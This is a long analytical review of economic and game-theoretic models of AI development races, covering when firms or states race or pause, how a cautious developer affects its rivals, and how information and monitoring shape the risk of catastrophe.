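The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level as damaging as the actual hazard does. The two are equal if the actual hazard is the same at every distance above that level.

A firm that slows down alone loses more than it would if both firms slowed down, because its rival keeps advancing. Its loss is (1 − *g*)*α*, so racing remains an equilibrium until the effective hazard rises above that amount. Two cutoffs therefore divide the hazard into three regions. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical case, where *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

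| Effective hazard | Which pattern is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Only pacing |

In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle region, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. If the firms start level with safety, each gets 0.400 per unit of its initial profit when both pace and 0.345 when both race, so both would gain about 16% from pacing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival never slows, the leader gets only 0.340, so it would rather keep racing.

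If firms discount future profits at 10% a year, the hazard of 0.9 corresponds to 3% a year. Racing adds about 6.7% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 3.3% a year from its rival's. Pacing is then an equilibrium at any hazard above 1.7% a year, and racing is an equilibrium at any hazard below 3.3% a year.

A more lucrative technology makes firms accept more danger. If racing added 40% a year to a firm's profit and took 30% from its rival's, the cutoffs would be 5% and 20% a year. The middle region is wide because most of what a firm gains from racing comes at its rival's expense, which is when trust matters most. These firms also count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms gave any weight to the harm to everyone else.

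Even where pacing is an equilibrium, the firms' capability may already be too far ahead of safety for them to choose it. They would have to pause until safety caught up, and the systems they had already built would remain dangerous in the meantime. With a constant hazard of 3% a year and the first set of yearly figures, two firms with equal capability would wait at most about 3.7 years. If safety needed longer than that, both would prefer to race. Firms that would accept an agreement today may therefore reject it later if capability gets further ahead of safety. Faster safety research shortens the wait and, in the model, also widens the range of hazards at which pacing is an equilibrium.

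Firms in the middle region can also enforce pacing by threatening that if either one departs from it, both will race forever. This is credible because racing is also an equilibrium there. The threat relies on each firm seeing what the other is doing, so hidden systems weaken it.

### Pauses that firms can end and stops they cannot

*Racing to Ruin*, the two economists' earlier model, assumes instead that a firm that stops can never restart. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Under these assumptions, the firms always stop eventually if the hazard rises far enough. At some point, each firm would want to stop if its rival did. Either firm can then end the race by stopping first, because it knows the other will follow.

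The firms stop later than both would like. If profits depend on capability as in the September model and the hazard rises as the frontier advances, the firms would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches *α* − *β*. But a firm whose rival has stopped gains at the full rate *α* from continuing, so it continues until the hazard reaches *α*. With the first set of yearly figures, the firms should stop when the hazard is 3.3% a year, but they stop when it is 6.7%.

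If one firm stopped at 3.3%, the other would carry on, and the first could not respond by starting again. In these models, firms can agree to a reversible pause at a lower level of danger because each can resume if the other cheats.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm sees some chance that its rival will never stop, and that it takes time to learn that a rival has stopped. They study the case where the danger is already high enough that a firm willing to stop would do so if its rival did. If firms have little trust that their rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two firms that are willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever. Two firms that would both rather stop can therefore still race to disaster because each suspects that the other never will.

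### Why Tan's players race however large the loss

Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when players deploy a dangerous AI. His model, first circulated in December 2025, has two players and a winner who takes everything. The AI is worth *V* if it works, which it does with probability *π*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. Deploying it costs *I*. The player that deploys first can expect

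*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

while the other can expect −(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Each prefers to lead as soon as *πV* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of working, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. A player then rushes to deploy if the AI is worth more than 12.5, even though deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the break-even value rises to 262.5, but the player still rushes at anything above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that in a large enough market, firms race for AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value.

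Tan sets the follower's payoff by assuming that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway. Tan is explicit about this, describing a race already under way in which the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The same cancellation occurs in the stag hunt when the rival builds. In both models, building is therefore the better choice against a rival that is certain to build. The models differ in whether anything could persuade the rival not to build.

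A small change to Tan's formula shows how much depends on this. Let *y* be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits, and suppose that nobody deploys otherwise. The player then deploys only if the AI is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Value needed if *D* is 100 | Value needed if *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (Tan's assumption) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
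| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The loss affects the result in every row except the first. When the catastrophe is very large, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would hold back triples the value a player needs before it deploys. Tan draws a similar contrast with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. By his account, the players in that model choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

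The cancellation also requires the rival's AI to be exactly as dangerous as the player's. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, so if the rival would deploy a year later, its system should be safer. Suppose the extra year raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%. Even a player that is sure the rival will deploy then needs a value of 18.75 when *D* is 100 and 75 when *D* is 1,000, instead of 12.5 in both cases. Tan's result therefore applies best at the very end of a race, when both sides have systems ready and neither can influence the other.

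The two approaches make opposite predictions about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces people a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. Tan expects a warning shot to change little by itself, but to speed up the race if each side believes it is the safer one. In the stag hunt, raising *D* lowers the threshold at which an agreement to pause becomes stable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evidence of a higher hazard can move firms out of the region where racing is the only equilibrium.

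Tan does think that changing the payoffs would work. In the example where a catastrophe costs 100, guaranteeing the runner-up 40% of the AI's value would raise the value at which players deploy from 12.5 to 62.5, which is where deployment starts to benefit the two players together. A single player breaks even at 37.5, but the joint threshold is higher because a catastrophe hurts both players.

This gap between private and common interest remains even if the rivals respond to danger, because each counts only its own loss. They may slow down somewhat and still go much faster than would be best for them as a group. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* makes the same point about laboratories that choose how fast to go, since each gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds. In an illustrative calculation, three racing laboratories get through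 the most dangerous period in 18 months, while under a common rule they would take 69.

### Whether states would accept a moratorium

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply the stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, to the United States and China. They grant Aschenbrenner's premise that advanced AI would give a decisive military advantage, and assume that states understand this and act rationally. They argue that a state falling behind would then have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people in command of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Both states should therefore prefer that neither builds it.

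In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 11% likely to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect. They also expect violations to be visible, since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, though they acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites.

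In another of their examples, holding back requires far more trust. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

The examples differ in how bad they assume a race to be, and the second leaves out the risks of war and of a domestic seizure of power. If these risks raised the total danger of building from 10% to 40%, then 60% confidence in China would be enough. The case for cooperation between states depends heavily on these risks, which are at least as hard to estimate as the risk of losing control.

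A state can also influence how likely its rival is to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains. In the stag hunt, a rival that is more likely to race undermines the assurance a state needs to stop, while a smaller prize makes stopping together stable at a lower level of risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a game between states could create conditions for cooperation.

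Roussel and colleagues ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a moratorium serves each state's own interest. In their model, each state either races or pauses. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, while pausing carries no risk. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. Although the model calls one option a pause, it compares careful development with hasty development, because a state that pauses can still win and there is no outcome in which nobody builds the AI.

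For two equal states in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, their formulas produce the same three regions as Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, there are two stable outcomes, one where both states race and one where both pause, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting is then less likely to decide who wins.

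Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see the potential harm as great. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and the new government safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not that leaders would give up a lead because of it. President Trump's refusal in September 2026 to slow down suggests that at least one would not.

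An unequal race gives a different result. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.0 and 3.7 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. Because the leader is still more likely to win, the total risk of catastrophe is only about 5%, compared with 15% if both had raced.

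## Whether a cautious developer slows its rivals or speeds them up

The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' unequal race can only race or pause. A real rival can also choose how much care to take, and a cautious developer may change that choice. The break-even calculation represents this effect as *r*₁ − *r*₀, where *r*₁ is the risk if the team enters and a rival wins, and *r*₀ is the risk if the team stays out. The difference is positive if entry provokes rivals, as *Against racing to AGI* argues, and negative if a developer that visibly holds back calms them.

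A cautious developer's effect on its rivals depends largely on whether it is new to the race. A newcomer gives them one more competitor to beat, while an established developer that slows down gives them one fewer.

### A fully careful team in the 2013 race

The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues has no team that refuses to cut safety. The results below come from changing one rule of the model's public-information game to add such a team, and they are not in the paper.

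Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. One has bound itself to a safety level of 1, while the other, an ordinary team, chooses the safety level with the best payoff. Without a rival, the ordinary team would gain nothing from haste, so it would be fully careful and the risk would be zero.

If the committed team enters and is weaker than the ordinary team, the ordinary team can still win with full safety, and the risk stays at zero. If the committed team is stronger by *d*, the ordinary team can win only by cutting its safety to just below 1 − *d*, which gives it a payoff of about 1 − *d*. If it lets the committed team win safely, its payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity. The ordinary team therefore cuts its safety and wins whenever *d* is less than *e*, and the risk is *d*. Otherwise, it lets the committed team win, and there is no risk.

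With two ordinary teams, the leader sets its safety at *d*/*e*, so the risk is 1 − *d*/*e*. The table compares the cases when *e* is 1.

| Lead of the stronger team | Stronger team is committed | Weaker team is committed | Both are ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the stronger team commits to perfect safety, this helps most when its lead is short. The rival then needs to give up only a tenth of its precautions to win, whereas a leader without the commitment would have given up nine-tenths of its own to stay ahead. When the lead is long, the commitment does harm. A leader without it can stay ahead while being almost fully careful, but one that insists on perfect safety lets a desperate rival overtake it.

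With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, a committed newcomer raises the average risk across all possible capabilities from zero to 17%, while an ordinary newcomer raises it to 42%. Even the committed team can't lower the risk, because its rival would have been perfectly safe alone.

An established team that becomes committed has a better effect. If the weaker of two ordinary teams commits, the risk falls from 42% to zero, because the leader no longer has to fear a hasty runner-up. If the stronger team commits, the risk falls only to 33%, and a leader that knows its lead is between 0.5 and 1 would raise the risk by committing.

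The comparison with a lone team is unfavorable to the newcomer, so suppose instead that two ordinary teams are already racing, with a risk of 42%. The stronger team has already cut its safety to stay ahead of the other, and it usually beats a committed newcomer without cutting further. The newcomer makes a difference only if it is stronger than both teams and leads the weaker one by more than 1, which happens in one race in six. In three-quarters of those races, the stronger ordinary team cuts its safety further and wins, which adds an average of 25 percentage points to the risk. In the other quarter, the newcomer wins and removes a risk that averages 75%. These effects cancel exactly, so the total risk remains 42%.

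The newcomer wins 4.2% of all races, which is exactly its break-even win probability. A stronger newcomer does no better. One at the top of the capability range wins a quarter of the races but provokes more safety cuts in the rest, and the total risk is again 42%, compared with 53% if the third team were an ordinary one. The newcomer's benefits and harms balance exactly only at an enmity of 1. At lower enmities, ordinary teams give way to the newcomer sooner, so the newcomer should lower the risk.

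### Commitments that rivals believe

In the resource model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one firm convincingly commits to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This explanation comes from an article on the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work.

A simple example, which uses invented numbers and is not the economists' own model, shows how this can happen. Each firm puts a share *x* of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its share of the total speed, and if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability *x*. A firm gets 1 if it wins safely and nothing otherwise. With two firms, each chooses an *x* of 0.33 in equilibrium, so the risk of catastrophe is 33%.

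If one developer commits to an *x* of 0.1, its rival's best response falls to 0.23 and the total risk falls to 19%. The rival slows down because it now wins more often, so it has more to lose if its own AI fails.

The effect is very different if both firms stay as they were and a third enters with an *x* of 0.1. The first two speed up from 0.33 to 0.36. The newcomer wins 12% of the time, and the total risk is 32.8%, almost the same as before. A newcomer with an *x* of 0.2 is still much safer than its rivals, but it raises the total risk to 34%. A degree of caution that helps in an established firm can therefore be useless or harmful in a new one.

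Above a critical market size, the firms in this model race even when the expected value is negative. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. In such a market, a cautious founder who expects the race to end badly could still have a selfish reason to join.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cutoff. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, more resources may let them spend more on safety as well as speed. Limiting their computing power could then make them less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

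The result most relevant to the race-to-safety argument is about a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and also encourage private firms to be more careful, so *r*₁ would be lower than *r*₀. The economists claim this benefit only in some environments, which neither their abstract nor the university's article specifies. They also describe it as a gain in welfare, which can include the benefits of AGI, so the risk may not be lower. The result supports the idea that cautious entry can help, but it doesn't establish that a private company, which has to compete for investors and customers, would have the same effect.

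### A model of three racing laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan estimates how strongly rivals react. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses a constant share for research to make its AI more capable. The rest serves customers.

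Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, which makes every later system less dangerous. It also means spending longer with each system, which adds some danger. With Gan's numbers, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces risk. He defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 gives a risk of 75%.

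A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory. If no catastrophe occurs, each laboratory keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth *Π*. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Gan sets this advantage so that a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, up from a third with no lead.

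Gan works out how long the laboratories would delay by comparing what a month of delay costs with what it saves. If a common rule slows all *N* laboratories together, nobody's chance of winning changes. The only cost is that everyone receives their money a month later, and the monthly discount rate, *r*, measures that cost. The industry should therefore keep delaying as long as the saving from another month, *V*, is greater than *r*.

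A laboratory that slows down alone saves less and pays more. Its own research produces only 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so a month's delay saves *V*/*N*. It loses *r* by waiting and also loses part of its chance at the prize, which costs it *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Here *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves its odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*). Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for accepting another month of delay:

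*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. For three laboratories, he sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 7.5% and *π* at one half. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, and most of it comes from competition for the prize. This is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
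|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These risks depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose *κ* so that three laboratories would spend 50% on research. Only the changes from that starting point are results of the model. If early arrival mattered half as much, three laboratories would spend only 8% on research and the risk would be 49%.

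For a single laboratory, the formula reduces to *r*, the same hurdle as under a common rule. As in Polborn's 2025 model, the largest increase in risk therefore comes with the second laboratory, which raises it from 6% to 53%. A third adds another 22 percentage points. These figures are for newcomers that race like everyone else.

### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan then holds one of the three laboratories to a lower research share and lets the other two respond.

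| Share used by the restrained laboratory | Share used by each rival | Risk | Risk if all three used the restrained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

If one laboratory almost stops, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve at the same research share. Most of the fall occurs because the restrained laboratory's own research no longer adds much danger. The rivals also slow down, but this accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. If they had continued at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%.

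The model does not support the fear that a leading developer would achieve nothing by slowing down, or that its rivals would cancel the benefit by speeding up. But the developer would give up nearly all its chance of the prize and still face a 57% risk of catastrophe. Gan notes that a voluntary pledge by all three developers to go slowly would not hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

The risk is 53% with two laboratories and 57% with two laboratories plus a third that has nearly stopped. This difference doesn't measure the effect of adding a cautious laboratory, because the danger from each laboratory also differs between the two cases. Gan's main model holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, so each laboratory produces half of the hazard when there are two and one-third when there are three.

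Gan also considers a version in which each laboratory's hazard stays the same however many others there are. With only two laboratories, the racing hurdle is 7.5%. A newcomer that does almost no capability research barely changes this, because it has almost no chance of winning. An ordinary newcomer raises the hurdle to 8.3%. A newcomer fast enough to win would also worry its rivals, so supporters of the race-to-safety argument cannot assume that it would have a good chance of winning without its rivals reacting.

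### When restraint makes rivals speed up

In Gan's model, rivals react only a little when one laboratory slows down, because two effects oppose each other. Each rival becomes more likely to win the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with one fewer competitor, an extra month's lead may also add more to its chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up.

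Gan finds which force is stronger when one of several equal laboratories slows down slightly. Its rivals slow down too if

*Π*/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2),

and speed up if *Π*/*B* is smaller. With two laboratories, the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business that every survivor keeps. With four it must be worth more than 8 times as much, and with five more than 15 times. Restraint is therefore more likely to provoke rivals in a crowded field.

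In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly 3 times *B*, so a small step back by one of three laboratories has no effect on the others. A larger step slows them, because they then have a good chance of winning and more to protect. With four laboratories and the same prize, if one left, each of the others would gain nearly 4% more from a month's head start. But they could not go any faster in Gan's example, because four laboratories already use all the computing power they can for research.

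The size of these effects depends on the estimated danger. If three racing laboratories face a 25% risk rather than 75%, their hurdle is only 1.7% a month, about 7 times the hurdle under a common rule. The common rule would cut the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If one laboratory slowed to the common rule's speed and its rivals did not react, the risk would be about 18.5%, so that laboratory's caution would still achieve around 30% of the common rule's reduction.

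The model cannot represent the view that the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%. At lower risks, discounting and shared hazard alone push the laboratories past a 50% research share, so no value of *κ* fits Gan's starting point. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those are not estimates for a rapid takeoff. There is also no value of *κ* that fits if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

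The laboratories in Gan's model also choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't answer a pause with a pause, or resume when a rival cheats, as the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can. His estimate that rivals slow only from 50% to 35% may therefore be too pessimistic if a developer's restraint starts a lasting exchange of concessions, or too optimistic if rivals don't believe the restraint will last.

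### Helping rivals to be safer

Anthropic and others claim that a cautious team can reduce risk through safety research even if it loses the race. Gan's model gives this some support. In one calculation, each month of safety work produces 25% more knowledge at every laboratory. If the laboratories all continued at the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%. This cancels about a quarter of the improvement, and the risk falls only to 66%. Even so, a newcomer whose published work had this effect would lower *r*₁ by 9 points.

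Spending more on safety has a similar result. If all the laboratories raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, they would also increase capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the risk would fall to 54%. Under a common rule, the risk would be 4% with the same safety share. Gan uses this calculation to assess the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which companies promise safety controls and audits but accept no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord can lower the risk but will not slow the race.

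Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model gives a compatible result when the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability exceeds the safety level. Even if safety advances almost as fast as capability does in an all-out race, there can still be an equilibrium in which both firms race. Safety research can therefore reduce the damage from a race without giving either firm enough reason to stop.

### Giving the cautious developer an advantage

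A government or donor might try to help by funding the more cautious of two developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. More computing power improves both performance and safety, but safety may become harder to achieve as performance rises.

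The economists solved the model numerically for many sets of values, including some where one developer paid half price for computing power. In their model, a cautious developer may believe that safety is harder to achieve than its rival thinks, or it may consider a disaster worse than its rival does.

For the first kind of caution, which developer it is better to help depends on how much the two disagree. If the rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, helping the cautious developer is better. If the two differ only somewhat, helping the cautious one often makes a disaster more likely. For the second kind, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the *less* cautious developer is better under many sets of values.

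This strange result depends on how each developer responds to pressure. When the cautious developer gains an advantage, its rival cuts safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to make up for that cut. When the less cautious developer gains the advantage, it is under less pressure and can spend more on safety, while its cautious rival is less willing to cut safety to catch up.

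The probability of disaster falls towards zero as a subsidy makes one developer's computing power almost free, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend freely on safety. But smaller subsidies may increase the danger. Similarly, in the 2013 game with a committed team, the risk rises with that team's lead until the lead reaches *e*, then drops to zero. In both cases, the risk is greatest when the advantage is large enough to worry rivals but too small to discourage them from competing.

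Two features of the model make it hard to apply these results directly to an altruistic developer. First, every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would spoil the victory or impose a cost. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer who cared only about safety would behave differently. Second, developers cannot join or leave the race, so the results concern helping a developer already in it.

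### Waiting to learn from a rival

Rivals may also hold back because they want someone else to take the first risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system immediately or spend a period testing it. Each system may be safe or unsafe. Tests catch only some unsafe systems, but releasing a system reveals to everyone whether it is safe. If the first system proves unsafe, its owner can withdraw it before the second period. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market after the other firm enters.

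Since AI companies use similar methods, one firm may learn about its own system from the other's experience. In the extreme case, either both systems are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose there is a 55% chance that they are unsafe. With the whole market, a safe system earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one loses 1. When both firms release, they share the profit or loss equally. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected payoffs for one firm.

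| Tests and market | Firm's choice | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests catch 70% of unsafe systems; first firm keeps 55% of the market | Release now | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| | Wait | 0.203 | 0.085 |
| Tests catch every unsafe system; first firm keeps 70% of the market | Release now | 0.175 | 0.215 |
| | Wait | 0.135 | 0.225 |

In the first situation, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If the rival releases its system, the firm would rather wait and see what happens. If the rival waits, the firm has nothing to watch, so it releases its own system. A cautious developer that always waits would therefore cause its competitor to release first.

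In the second situation, each firm does best to copy its rival. A firm learns nothing from its rival's release that its own tests would not show, and it loses more of the market by waiting. Both firms would do better if both waited, but each releases if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to the fear of missing out. A cautious developer would prevent this outcome if it could convincingly promise to wait.

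Better testing and a larger first-mover advantage both change this result. Better tests make a rival's release less useful as an experiment. A larger advantage means a firm loses more by waiting, and if the advantage is large enough, the firm may release early whatever its rival does. When tests are good, greater similarity between the systems also makes an early race more likely. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, in which case both firms compete in the second period, when a head start is valuable.

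Choi and colleagues also find that, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, firms go from releasing earlier than would maximise their joint profits to releasing later. If an unsafe release costs as much as a safe one earns and firms weigh the model's two periods equally, neither firm releases early once that chance exceeds about 73%, as long as testing is informative enough to guide a later release.

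A firm can learn from a rival's failure only if the damage is limited. In this model, the firm that releases an unsafe system pays for the damage and withdraws the system, and the other firm carries on with better information. Neither firm could carry on this way after a catastrophe that harmed everyone, so the result applies to early systems whose failures would be serious but repairable. A developer might let a rival release such a system first and still race that rival to build the more powerful system that follows.

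## Whether knowing rivals' progress adds to the danger

The models differ on how knowing a rival's progress affects the danger. This knowledge is separate from whether the rival's system is safe, which a firm can learn by waiting for its release. In the 2013 arms-race model, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. The results of several later models favour openness.

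The models' results differ mainly because the players learn different things at different times. In the 2013 model, teams learn about capabilities before choosing a safety level, which they can't change afterwards. In some later models, firms watch each other throughout the race and can respond if a rival speeds up. In another, they share the discoveries themselves.

### Learning who is ahead before a single choice

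Emery-Xu and colleagues stay closest to the 2013 model. Each of two states knows neither side's capability, only its own, or both, and then chooses its safety level once. The main change is that luck also affects who wins, though less as the decisiveness of the race, *m*, rises.

Luck makes a large difference to two states that know they are level. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *mε*/4, and each extra win is worth *es*, as in the 2013 model. The state would have won half the races anyway, so the cut costs it *ε*/2. Benefit equals cost when

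*s* = 2/(*em*).

With an enmity of 1, equally capable states take full precautions if *m* is 2, a third of them if *m* is 6, and none if luck plays no part. The next table shows the probability of disaster, by the same reasoning, for states with different capabilities when each knows its own capability and the other's.

| Gap in capability | *m* is 2 | *m* is 6 | No luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% | 100% |
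| 0.5 | 8% | 52% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 19% | 0% |

If luck plays no part in who wins, as in the 2013 model, a lead of 1 makes the race perfectly safe. Once luck plays some part, a state that is far behind can still win but has little reason to be careful. When *m* is 6 and the gap is 1, the trailing state wins 18% of the time with a safety level of only 0.2, and it accounts for three-quarters of the risk.

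Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that states that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as states that know only their own. Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on *m*. In their main example, with a capability range of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, the 2013 formulas, which leave out luck, give a risk of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public. With luck included, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6. Above 6, private knowledge is safer, but its advantage almost vanishes as luck disappears.

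As luck plays a larger part in who wins, states restore their safety precautions faster when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own. With public capabilities, the two states end up with nearly equal scores, so even a little luck makes the result close to a coin toss, and a small cut in safety gains much less than it would without luck. With private capabilities, the states usually finish further apart, so a little luck changes their chances less.

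Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness helps early in a new field, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed, and that secrecy is safer near the end of the race. They cite the early work on nuclear weapons. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 American officials could forecast the remaining work quite accurately, and they spent far more to speed it up. This fits the model, but the war would also explain much of the change.

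The "missile gap" of the late 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. The United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, when it had about 40, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. *Information in risky technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, describes this kind of mistake, in which actors wrongly believe they are behind and then enter a dangerous race. Openness could have prevented it, but the Soviet government gained prestige from the bluff and would have had to admit its weakness to correct the mistake.

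Knowing that a rival is close can have the opposite effect. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led the United States to hurry a satellite programme that had been a low priority. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat South Africa as close to the leader, which is debatable, since it was far behind both superpowers. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

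### Why restraint needs monitoring

Secrecy near the finish is advisable only when developers are already racing. If they are holding back together, it gives each of them a chance to cheat.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can keep to a slower pace because each would notice and respond if the other sped up. In an extension of the model, new capability stays hidden for a fixed time, *L*, until its owner deploys it. A firm that abandons the slower pace therefore works at full speed for *L* before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed at which safety advances. Both firms then race, so the rival never catches up.

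Suppose, as in an earlier example, that racing adds 40% a year to a firm's own profit and takes 30% a year from its rival's, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard above the safety level is 15% a year and that firms discount future profits at 15% a year. Keeping to the slower pace is then worth 10 times a firm's current annual profit. Cheating is worth 5 times that profit if the rival notices at once, and 20 times if the rival never notices. Cheating becomes more profitable than keeping to the slower pace if the rival takes more than about eight years to notice, or much less time at lower hazards.

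| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which the firms can sustain the slower pace |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 2.0 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years |
| 15% | 8.1 years |

Below 5% a year, the firms cannot sustain the slower pace, whatever the delay. At 20% or above, they can sustain it however long the delay, because a firm would rather stay safe even if it expects its rival to race.

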